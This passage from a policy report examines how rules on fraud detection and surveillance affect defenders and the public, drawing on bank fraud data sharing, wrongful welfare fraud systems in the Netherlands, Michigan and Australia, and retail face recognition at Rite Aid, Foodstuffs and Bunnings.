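A fraudster whom one bank has caught can open an account at another, so banks want to warn each other. At present they have to work out for themselves how far data protection law lets them do so. The new regulation will give them a clear legal basis for sharing information and require them to share it when they have objective reasons for suspicion. They may share details of the suspected fraud, the account or payment involved and the reasons for suspicion, but not the customer's normal login behaviour, such as how she usually uses her device.

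According to Arnal, banks must jointly assess the privacy risks before they start sharing data, and may keep the data for no more than five years after the suspicious payment. A bank may not drop a customer, or make it harder for someone to open an account, solely because another bank has named that person; it has to assess the information itself. Without this rule, one bank's false positive could shut an innocent person out of every bank in the country.

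Arnal supports data sharing but sees two weaknesses. The law fixes the categories of data that banks may share, so they may be unable to share a new kind of warning sign until legislators or regulators act. That is a handicap in the strict sense, because fraudsters change their methods faster than the EU amends regulations. She also objects that social networks and phone companies, where many scams begin, have weaker duties to share than banks do.

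In *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, Peter Swire, a law professor at Georgia Tech, argues for a safe harbour, or an exception from limits on data transfers, so that defenders can share security data between countries. He extends the argument to fraud, citing a survey in which most anti-fraud leaders at large financial institutions said that 50% to 70% of confirmed fraud involved cyber data. The survey supports connecting fraud teams with security teams, but it doesn't measure how much money banks lose because data can't cross a border.

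The regulation also lets banks learn more about their customers. Nonnemann (2026), a compliance consultant, points out in *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring* that it expressly allows them to process especially sensitive data where their duties require it. Payments to a clinic or a mosque can reveal a person's health or religion, so this permission affects customers who are not suspected of fraud.

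None of this is law yet. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that governments approved the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks will probably not have to follow it before autumn 2028.

### Accounts frozen in error

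In the largest documented case, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in December 2022 that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts over the years because a faulty automated filter suspected fraudulent deposits. Customers lost access to all the money they had at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. The bureau said the bank could have taken other steps that would not have harmed them. A European bank using the same filter would have none of the AI Act's high-risk duties for it, because the filter judges deposits, not creditworthiness.

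Bank of America made a similar mistake with the prepaid cards on which American states paid unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The same bureau found that a faulty fraud detection program had automatically frozen people's accounts and that the bank gave them little recourse when there had been no fraud. The bureau and a second regulator fined the bank a total of $225 million in July 2022.

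Comparable European figures are scarce. In Britain, banks closed about 343,000 accounts over concerns about financial crime in 2021-22, up from about 45,000 in 2016-17, according to Financial Conduct Authority data. Many of those customers were presumably criminals, but nobody has published how many were innocent. The new EU regulation will require banks to report how many refunds they pay and refuse, but its list does not mention mistaken blocks. The EBA still has to write the detailed reporting standards and could ask how many blocks banks lifted after review.

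Customers will get better remedies than before. Under the agreed text, a bank that blocks a card or other means of payment must tell the customer the specific reasons, either before the block or immediately after it. The bank must check within two business days whether the reasons still hold, and lift the block once they no longer do. Customers must be able to ask for the block to be lifted at any time, free of charge, and to reach a human during business hours. If Wells Fargo had been under such a rule, most of its customers might have had their money back within days.

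These rights have a gap where the harm can be worst. A bank need not give its reasons if another law forbids disclosing them, and anti-money-laundering law bars a bank from telling a customer that it has reported her as suspicious. A customer whom a model wrongly links to money laundering may therefore lose her account without learning why, which leaves her unable to correct the mistake. The two-day review covers only blocked means of payment, so a bank can avoid it by closing the whole account.

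## Welfare fraud systems in the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia

The AI Act exempts banks' fraud detection from its high-risk duties but makes no such exception for public benefits. Earlier cases in the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia explain the difference. Governments there used fraud systems to demand money from several hundred thousand people, many of whom owed nothing or had made an honest mistake.

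The defender in these cases is a benefits agency. It faces gangs that claim in other people's names and individuals who lie about their income, but it also has to check claims from everyone else, including people who misread a form.

### A benefit that paid first and checked later

Dutch parents can claim part of the cost of childcare from the state, and about 583,000 households do. The tax authority pays within eight weeks, usually before it can check the claim, and recovers any overpayment later. This helps parents who can't pay a nursery in advance, but it also makes fraud easier. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes one such fraud. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts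 for them and claimed benefits in their names. The Bulgarians received some cash and a trip home. Politicians had wanted a harder line on fraud since 2011, and this case pushed the tax authority further toward one.

Officials also recovered money on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs might have to repay everything. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, who thought it absurd to demand €10,000 from someone who couldn't justify €10. He said the law did not require the tax office to do this and blamed the Council of State, the highest administrative court, for allowing it. The policy made every other error worse, because any check that found a missing receipt could ruin a family.

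### The risk model

From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications staff should examine. The model was trained on past applications, both correct and incorrect. It compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Each month staff received the 100 applications with the highest scores, but could not see which indicators had produced the scores. They could hold up a payment while they asked the parent for evidence.

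One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Foreign nationality raised the score, but not enough on its own to send an application to staff for review. The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. Officials thought public information and a better application form had reduced the number of incorrect claims.

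The regulator judged the citizenship indicator unlawful because the tax authority could have managed with less intrusive data, and discriminatory because nothing justified the distinction. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends largely on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that and used citizenship as a crude stand-in.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) presents the model as a case of discrimination by an unregulated algorithm. However, Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, staff would have checked about 7,000 between 2013 and 2018, far too few to explain the number of families harmed. Most of the damage came from what officials did by hand.

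### Nationality as a clue to organised fraud

A separate team, CAF, pursued people who organised fraud, often through childcare agencies. Its investigations started from tips, such as a childminder's impossible working hours or many logins from one internet address. Staff then collected data, including nationality, on every parent connected with the tip, because they believed a shared background could point to an organised group.

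Benefits staff searched by nationality alone in two cases in 2014. In one, tax inspectors had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from one internet address that they traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The inspectors suspected that somebody was exploiting these Ghanaians. Benefits staff responded by pulling the records of every Ghanaian citizen who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit, and found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In the other case, two identity numbers from an old fraud inquiry became active again. Staff pulled the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013, classed 246 as risky and decided to send them letters about attending a tax office counter. In a letter to parliament, the government described the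 rule for applicants who failed to appear as "no show, no money".

Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that in 2014 the tax authority abruptly stopped payments to hundreds of families because of fraud signals and asked them for evidence only afterwards. The authority turned out to be right about 27 families. Even if "hundreds" means only 200, it was wrong about more than 85% of them.

The victims' childcare providers noticed the problem before any auditor did. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) describes a daycare centre in Almere where half the parents had lost the subsidy, nearly all of them from foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven saw that an official was keeping records on parents with two nationalities. Both went to the regulator. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data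 on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the head of its benefits department admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said "We were misled several times," according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

The government still disputes part of the charge. It told members of the Tweede Kamer that staff could see a claimant's second nationality but did not select claimants on that basis, and that the regulator had not found that they did. The regulator did find that the tax authority unlawfully kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens and unlawfully used nationality in both the model and its search for organised fraud. Tax officials later admitted to the regulator that they had gone too far.

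### Fines and compensation

The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the nationality data (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). In April 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), the list held 270,000 people, and Wolfsen said the authority had often labelled people wrongly for more than six years. The largest part of the second fine was €1 million for having no legal basis for the list. It also included €750,000 for incorrect and outdated information and €450,000 for waiting over a year to ask the authority's own privacy officer for advice (EDPB, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, 2022).

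These sums are far smaller than the compensation. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports a budget approaching €12 billion. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, hopes to finish by the end of 2027. On 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court published a ruling that the State is also liable for harm to a victim's children. Three members of parliament raised the ruling with the government a week later (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

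The official number of victims is too high, though. Seven people closely involved in assessing parents told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and ministers ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. If NRC's sources are right, perhaps 20,000 families were real victims. The €12 billion is therefore a fair measure of what the state's errors have cost the taxpayer, but not of what families suffered.

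### The court ruling against SyRI

The Dutch social affairs ministry had its own system for finding fraud, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). When local authorities or other agencies asked, it linked their records, which could cover 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and benefits. It then looked for combinations that suggested fraud, such as two people who had registered at different addresses but appeared to live together, or a benefit claimant with savings that the local authority didn't know about.

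The Hague District Court (2020) describes as much of the method as the State revealed. Each indicator carried points, with rarer ones carrying more, and anyone whose total reached a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. An analyst removed obvious errors, and the ministry sent the remaining names to the agencies as risk reports, which it could keep for two years without telling the people concerned.

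Several civil society groups sued. The State refused to disclose the indicators, arguing that citizens could change their conduct to avoid them. This is a serious argument for secrecy, since a fraudster who knows the cut-off can stay below it. But without the indicators, the judges could not check whether they worked or whether they singled out poor people and immigrants. That bias was a real risk because the agencies had used SyRI only in districts they regarded as problem areas. The judges also had no way to test the State's claim that SyRI did not learn from data, so they assumed it was true.

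In February 2020 the court held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted much of the State's case, including that fraud was serious enough to justify new measures. The State had put welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and social security fraud at €153 million. The judges said risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. They objected that the law kept the model secret without other safeguards to make up for it, and let the agencies decide which data they needed. Confidential inspection by an independent body might have met much of this objection without revealing the model to fraudsters.

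The judgment took a tool away from defenders, but they had begun only five projects with it in the six years since the law took effect. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities were among the users. The claimants said the projects had produced nothing, and the court did not need to decide whether they were right. Agencies kept their power to share data with each other.

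### MiDAS in Michigan

From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its new computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases without human backup, including some that dated from 2007, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in that time.

The agency first re-examined 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93% (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017)). Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, demanded that it review the others. The results of the full review appeared in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers penalties that claimants had not appealed:

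| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

MiDAS's precision when it worked alone was therefore about 15%. A bank can tolerate that rate if a flag leads only to a text message, but in Michigan a flag led to a fraud penalty. Investigators did better but still got nearly half their cases wrong. They may have had harder cases, and they started from files that already suggested fraud.

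According to the review, in most of the reversed cases the agency had overpaid people who had not meant to cheat. The computer often identified the overpayment correctly but wrongly treated it as fraud, because wage records contain no information about intent. In other cases the claimant had been entitled to the benefit all along. Employers report wages by the quarter, while people claim by the week, so someone who earned all her wages in January and lost her job in February could look as if she had been working in March.

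Steve Gray, who represented claimants, helped expose the faults, and the governor later put him in charge of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million and settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement put in writing the reforms it had made since it stopped automatic fraud decisions. Bridge Michigan reports a further payout in 2022 and a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

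### Robodebt in Australia

Australia made the same mistake about time periods on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared tax records with the income that people on benefits had reported. Tax records show a year's income, but Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. The scheme divided the yearly figure evenly across fortnights and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

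Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work, then claims benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her wages come to A$500 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have left A$8,000 of income unreported during her claim, and the government sends her a debt notice, although she reported everything correctly.

Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent, which also links it to multiple suicides. The Conversation reports that activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid lawyers exposed the scheme. The Federal Court found income averaging unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes,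 called the scheme "crude and cruel". The commission found that it gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

The inquiry also found evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, which lawyers used to reopen an earlier settlement. According to BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing the total redress to about A$2.4 billion. Most of that, A$1.76 billion, is debts the government cancelled or refunded. Some of the people whose debts it cancelled had presumably been overpaid, so the 440,000 is not the number of false accusations, which nobody has had to work out.

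### Fixed rules did most of the harm

| System | Method | Who acted on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare risk model | Machine learning | Staff, who could not see the reasons |
| SyRI | Points and a cut-off; no machine learning, by the State's account | Agencies, after an analyst's check |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | The computer alone until August 2015, or an investigator |
| Robodebt | Division of yearly income | The debt collection process |
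| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Machine learning | City staff |

The two systems that produced the most false accusations, MiDAS and Robodebt, used no machine learning. They did damage because they applied a bad inference to everybody and made claimants disprove it. The AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a European government could repeat Robodebt without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection and benefits law would still apply.

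### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal and tried to do better. City officials wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out the social assistance applications that needed investigation. They limited it to 15 pieces of information about each applicant, trained it on past cases and analysed it for bias. They also consulted the Participatieraad, a citizen council on work and income (Openresearch.amsterdam, *Slimme Check*, 2024), and ran a pilot before deciding whether to adopt the model.

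Smart Check looked promising at first. In the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam wrote that the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation. The city also said the model treated people more equally than the existing process on nearly all sensitive characteristics, including age, nationality and country of birth.

Then the city tried it on live applications. MIT Technology Review, the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and the pilot data, and published their investigation in 2025. An early version had wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so the team had adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also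 sent more people for investigation, with little sign that it chose them better than caseworkers did. Officials concluded that it was neither fair nor effective enough, and the city dropped it.

A model trained on past cases learns which applications staff found suspicious, which is only loosely related to who was cheating. Correcting its errors on old data also doesn't guarantee that the corrections will hold for next year's applicants. Any city that copied the method would face both problems.

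No rule forced Amsterdam to drop the model. Before the model had ruined anyone, the pilot showed officials that they would lose very little detection by dropping it. Caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and the city's own analysis before the pilot had found them less even-handed than the model. Amsterdam could now test its caseworkers as it tested the model, by comparing how often they wrongly investigate people from different groups.

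### Organised attackers and ordinary claimants

None of these governments seems to have published a reliable breakdown of cases into organised fraud, individual dishonesty and mistakes. The available evidence suggests that the systems mostly caught mistakes. Michigan reversed 70% of the fraud findings it reviewed, mostly because the claimant had not intended to cheat. Bridge Michigan also reported that claimants' inadvertent errors accounted for 78% of the state's improper denials of benefits in one year.

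Organised fraud, unlike a parent's miscount of her childcare hours, leaves signs that somebody is running many claims. The Bulgarian gang needed addresses, bank accounts and identity numbers for many people at once. In the Ghanaian case, up to 40 people's tax returns a day came from one internet address, and in the second Bulgarian case, old identity numbers reappeared.

Nationality is a poor way to identify a fraud gang, because the people named on the claims are often being used by it. The Bulgarians who travelled to the Netherlands got a little cash, while the organisers kept the benefits. Searching for everyone with the same passport mainly finds people the gang could have exploited, along with thousands who have nothing to do with it.

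The two kinds of case also need different responses. An agency that suspects a gang should hold the payment, since it will probably never get the money back. If one claimant's figures don't match, the agency should ask her about them and recover anything she owes, without a penalty unless it can show that she lied. The Dutch tax authority cut off families before asking for evidence, while Michigan penalised mistakes as fraud.

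### The officials' case for tougher controls

Officials can point to Michigan's large losses when pandemic claims surged after the state had ended automatic fraud decisions. An audit found that the agency had overpaid more than $6 billion on claims after March 2020 that staff should have flagged for review as possible fraud, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). The Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* reports a higher estimate. The earlier refunds of $20.8 million are about a three-hundredth of the audit's figure, so on money alone, wrongly accusing people looks far cheaper than missing fraud.

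The reforms probably didn't cause the loss, so it isn't a strong argument that rules handicap defenders. The agency had agreed not to let a computer declare anyone guilty of fraud, but it could still use one to flag claims and hold payments, and it did so on a huge scale. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a free-market think tank, cites another audit showing that the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. The agency closed most of them with the help of rules in MiDAS. It had made no payment in nearly 80% of the roughly 800,000 cases still open, so some honest claimants must have waited a long time for money.

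MiDAS's fraud verdicts were also unsuited to this kind of theft. A penalty imposed months later does nothing to a thief who claimed under a stolen name, and may fall on the person whose name was stolen. Comparing Michigan with states that never had such a system could settle how much the reforms cost. If those states lost a similar share of their payments, the officials would have to look elsewhere for the cause of Michigan's losses. In *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency complained that the auditors had ignored the context, and promised better technology and more prosecutions.

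The Dutch government defended the CAF team by telling parliament that, as far as it knew, the team had investigated signs of organised fraud in good faith. The benefit was also exposed to fraud, since the Bulgarian case was real and a system that pays before it checks will attract more like it. But good faith doesn't explain why the tax authority needed nationality data, and the regulator noted that the authority could not substantiate the need when asked.

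### How much detection the rules cost

The rules stopped these agencies from using nationality to choose whom to check, running SyRI, declaring fraud by computer alone, and treating average income as proof of a debt. The first and last of these practices were of little use. Nationality had stopped improving the Dutch model before the regulator reported, and the average income figure was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Michigan lost speed, because an investigator needs time for each case, but speed doesn't help much when an agency is wrong 85% of the time. Only the SyRI ruling may have reduced fraud detection, and its five projects have no published results, so they give no reason to think the loss was large.

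The rules did not make gangs better equipped. A gang that recruits people to claim benefits in their own names doesn't need AI, and its members gain nothing when an agency stops checking Ghanaian parents. SyRI's closure might help fraudsters, but so few districts had used it that most fraudsters never had to evade it.

These cases make an exemption for welfare fraud detection hard to defend. In practice, all three governments exempted themselves for years, and claimants, childcare providers, lawyers and journalists had to find the errors. Agencies that want room to detect fraud have better options. They can keep their indicators secret from the public if an independent inspector sees them, test a model on live cases as Amsterdam did, and, most importantly, ask for evidence before they stop a family's income.

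In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination. If such a halt covered searches for many claims from one internet address or bank account, it would remove the most useful defence against gangs. The childcare scandal is no reason to stop those searches.

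## Face recognition against shoplifters: Rite Aid and the New Zealand supermarket trial

A shop that thinks a known thief has just walked in has a minute or two to decide what to do, whereas a benefits agency that doubts a claim can write to the claimant and ask for evidence. Some retailers use face recognition to help staff decide, and regulators have examined three of them closely. An American regulator banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using it for five years, and New Zealand's privacy regulator found a supermarket trial lawful. In Australia, a tribunal overruled the privacy regulator in favour of a hardware chain.

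### How a shop matches faces with a watchlist

The shop builds a watchlist, a database of photographs of people it wants to keep out or monitor. Cameras then photograph everyone who comes in. Software turns each face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a score for how likely the two pictures are to show the same person. If the score passes a threshold, staff get an alert, usually with both pictures.

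The shop chooses the match threshold, and a lower one flags more innocent people, as in bank fraud detection. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each entry is another person a shopper might resemble. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A shop with 5,000 visitors a day and 100 people on its list makes 500,000 comparisons a day and can expect a false alert every other day. With 20,000 people on the list, it can expect 100 a day.

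Poor photographs make this worse. A blurred or shadowed picture, or one where a hat hides half the face, lacks many of the details that distinguish one person from another, so the software may score it as similar to many people. A bad picture on the watchlist can set off false alerts in every shop that uses the list, whereas a bad picture of a customer at the door affects only that visit.

### The case against Rite Aid

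The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023, alleging that the company used face recognition to "drive and keep persons of interest out" of its stores (FTC, 2023). The system ran from 2012 to 2020 in hundreds of stores, mostly in and around large cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. Rite Aid did not tell customers about it and instructed employees not to reveal it.

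The watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people, because Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The company generally kept the pictures indefinitely, and many were stills from security cameras or photos from employees' phones. Rite Aid's standard called for even lighting and a face turned to the camera, but one employee told the supplier that most of the images from its face recognition cameras were inadequate. Many of the incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

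Rite Aid employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. In the same months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the picture. During one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. A picture that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and all of those outcomes were "Bad Match".

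Nobody can work out the system's overall precision, because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. Masks probably made matching harder during the part of the period that fell in the pandemic, but the company had no error rate from before the pandemic either.

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, and alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in mainly Black or Asian areas and for people on the list with typically feminine names. The FTC had to rely on this indirect evidence of unequal error rates because Rite Aid never measured how errors varied by race or sex.

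Employees generally did not see the scores. Most watchlist entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to call out the person's name first, but most entries had no name. When the instruction was only to observe a customer or offer service, employees more often recorded asking the customer to leave than observing. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

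Rite Aid had not asked either of its two suppliers for evidence of accuracy, and the first supplier's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. The company ran a pilot in a few stores without measuring false matches. An internal presentation arguing for expansion listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

A federal judge signed the settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), in February 2024. It bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and any algorithms derived from them. If the company later uses any automated biometric system for security, it must test the system for accuracy and bias, tell people when it puts them on a watchlist and shut the system down if it can't control the risks.

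Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court tested them. According to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, the company said it had piloted the technology in a limited number of stores, had stopped more than three years earlier, and fundamentally disagreed with the FTC. The ban therefore applied to a tool Rite Aid had already stopped using.

The FTC gave no figures for theft or violence that the system had prevented. Alvaro Bedoya, one of its commissioners, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) that biased surveillance makes stores less safe. He had no crime figures to support this, but it is plausible, since a guard confronting an innocent customer can't watch anybody else.

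### The trial in 25 supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island franchises 328 supermarkets in New Zealand and wanted to reduce theft, assaults and threats. The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended that it hold a trial first, and monitored it. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* gives the first three figures in this table, and RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) the others:

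| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of the same person | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| Misidentified shoppers whom staff approached | 9 |
| Misidentified shoppers whom staff asked to leave | 2 |

Each store received an alert about once every three days. Staff confirmed 69% of the alerts, a far better rate than that of Michigan's benefits computer when it ran without human review.

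The Foodstuffs watchlist was for people who had seriously misbehaved, and excluded under-18s and vulnerable people, according to B2B News' *Foodstuffs’ live facial recognition trial successful but with privacy concerns* (2025). Staff had to check each alert before acting on it. The system deleted 99.999% of scanned faces within a minute.

Webster concluded in June 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He found that scanning everyone who entered was highly intrusive, but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. His finding covers only the trial as Foodstuffs ran it. He wanted further improvements before the company made the system permanent or put it in more stores.

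The trial did not show whether the software was more likely to misidentify people from some groups. The software came from overseas, and nobody had tested it on New Zealand's population, so Webster could not rule out a bias against Māori and Pacific people. The consumer group Consumer NZ pointed out that Foodstuffs had not recorded the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. With only nine known cases, even a complete record could not have established a pattern. A fairer test would run the software on photographs of volunteers from each group and count the errors.

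### Did the cameras reduce crime?

In a summary of the findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) said the system was effective at reducing harmful behaviour, especially serious violent incidents, but advised "a degree of caution" about the results. Foodstuffs North Island (2026) quotes the inquiry's more confident statement that the system made "a substantial difference" to serious crime by repeat offenders.

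Comparing the stores with other supermarkets gives better evidence than counting incidents before and after the cameras arrived, because it accounts for changes that affect all the stores, such as rising prices or a police campaign. But the two groups of stores may still differ. If a store joins a trial because it has just had an unusually bad year, incidents will probably fall anyway, since such years are seldom followed by worse ones. Choosing at random which stores got the cameras would have dealt with this.

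Offenders who moved to other shops could also distort the comparison. If staff turned a man away from a supermarket with the system and he then threatened somebody at one without it, the gap between the two would widen even though the total number of incidents had stayed the same. Incident counts also depend on what staff write down, which may change when they know someone is evaluating their store.

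The 1,208 confirmed matches amount to about one per store every four days. If each match prevented at most one incident, the system could have directly stopped no more than 1,208, and any larger fall in incidents would have to come from offenders who stayed away because they knew about the cameras.

The system therefore probably reduced serious incidents in these stores, but the evidence is weaker for other shops. It also doesn't show that face recognition was the best use of the money. Webster wanted to know how it compared with less intrusive methods, and testing that directly would require a third group of stores that spent the same amount on extra guards.

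### What the safeguards cost

Deleting face scans quickly barely affects a shop's ability to spot people on its watchlist as they enter, because the software has already compared the scans with the list. But the shop can no longer search old scans, for example to find out how often a newly identified thief had visited before. Staff can answer some of those questions from ordinary security footage, though more slowly.

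Staff checks mainly reduced harm. Employees approached nine misidentified shoppers, but if they had acted on every alert, they could have confronted people over as many as 534 unconfirmed matches. Checking delays the response a little, and staff may sometimes dismiss a real offender. Foodstuffs could estimate how often this happens by having trained examiners review the rejected alerts.

The limits on the watchlist reduce what the system can catch. Someone who steals chocolate every week may never set off an alert. But a short list also produces fewer false alerts, and staff who get one alert every three days have more time to examine each one than staff who get several a day.

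The trial found a benefit with all these safeguards in place, so they did not make the system useless. It can't show whether a system without them would have prevented more crime, because none of the 25 stores used one. Rite Aid's system had almost none of these safeguards, and there is no public evidence that it prevented more crime.

### Bunnings and the exemption for serious crime

Australia's Privacy Act normally requires a business to get consent before it collects sensitive information such as a face template. Requiring consent would defeat a watchlist, since a known offender would refuse. The Act has an exception for a "permitted general situation", and the hardware chain Bunnings relied on it to scan the faces of everyone who entered 62 of its stores between 2018 and 2021.

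In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that Bunnings had broken the law. On 4 February 2026, according to the law firm Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, the Administrative Review Tribunal held that the exception applied, because Bunnings had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft. *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, from Kind's office, the OAIC, lists the tribunal's other reasons: Bunnings stores are large and sell axes, drills and screwdrivers that customers can use as weapons, and the company had limited the data it kept and secured it.

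The tribunal upheld some of Kind's findings, agreeing that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning and should have carried out a formal, documented risk assessment. The exception therefore freed Bunnings from asking for consent but not from its other duties. It is also narrower than the AI Act's exemption for fraud detection, because an Australian shop has to show that it has a serious crime problem.

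Kind did not appeal, and her office issued new guidance in July that still sets a high bar. It told retailers to treat the ruling as a useful case study, not as "a green light". Margarita Vladimirova of Monash University warns in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* that the technology could spread through shops and other private premises. Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reported that the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths were running trials by September.

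In August 2025 Kind ruled against the discount chain Kmart, which had used face recognition to combat refund fraud. The tribunal will hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026). If the tribunal accepts refund fraud as a sufficient reason, almost any large shop could qualify for the exception.

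Bunnings has some grounds for complaint about the delay. It had already stopped scanning in 2021, but Kind's ruling blocked it from resuming for about 15 months, until the tribunal overturned the main finding. If the New Zealand result applies to hardware stores, the system could have prevented some of the assaults and threats that staff and customers suffered in that time. But the company itself will take another year to bring the cameras back.

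### Retailers, shop workers and privacy groups

Bunnings announced on 1 December that it would install face recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025-26. Bunnings will delete the faces of people not on the watchlist within two seconds.

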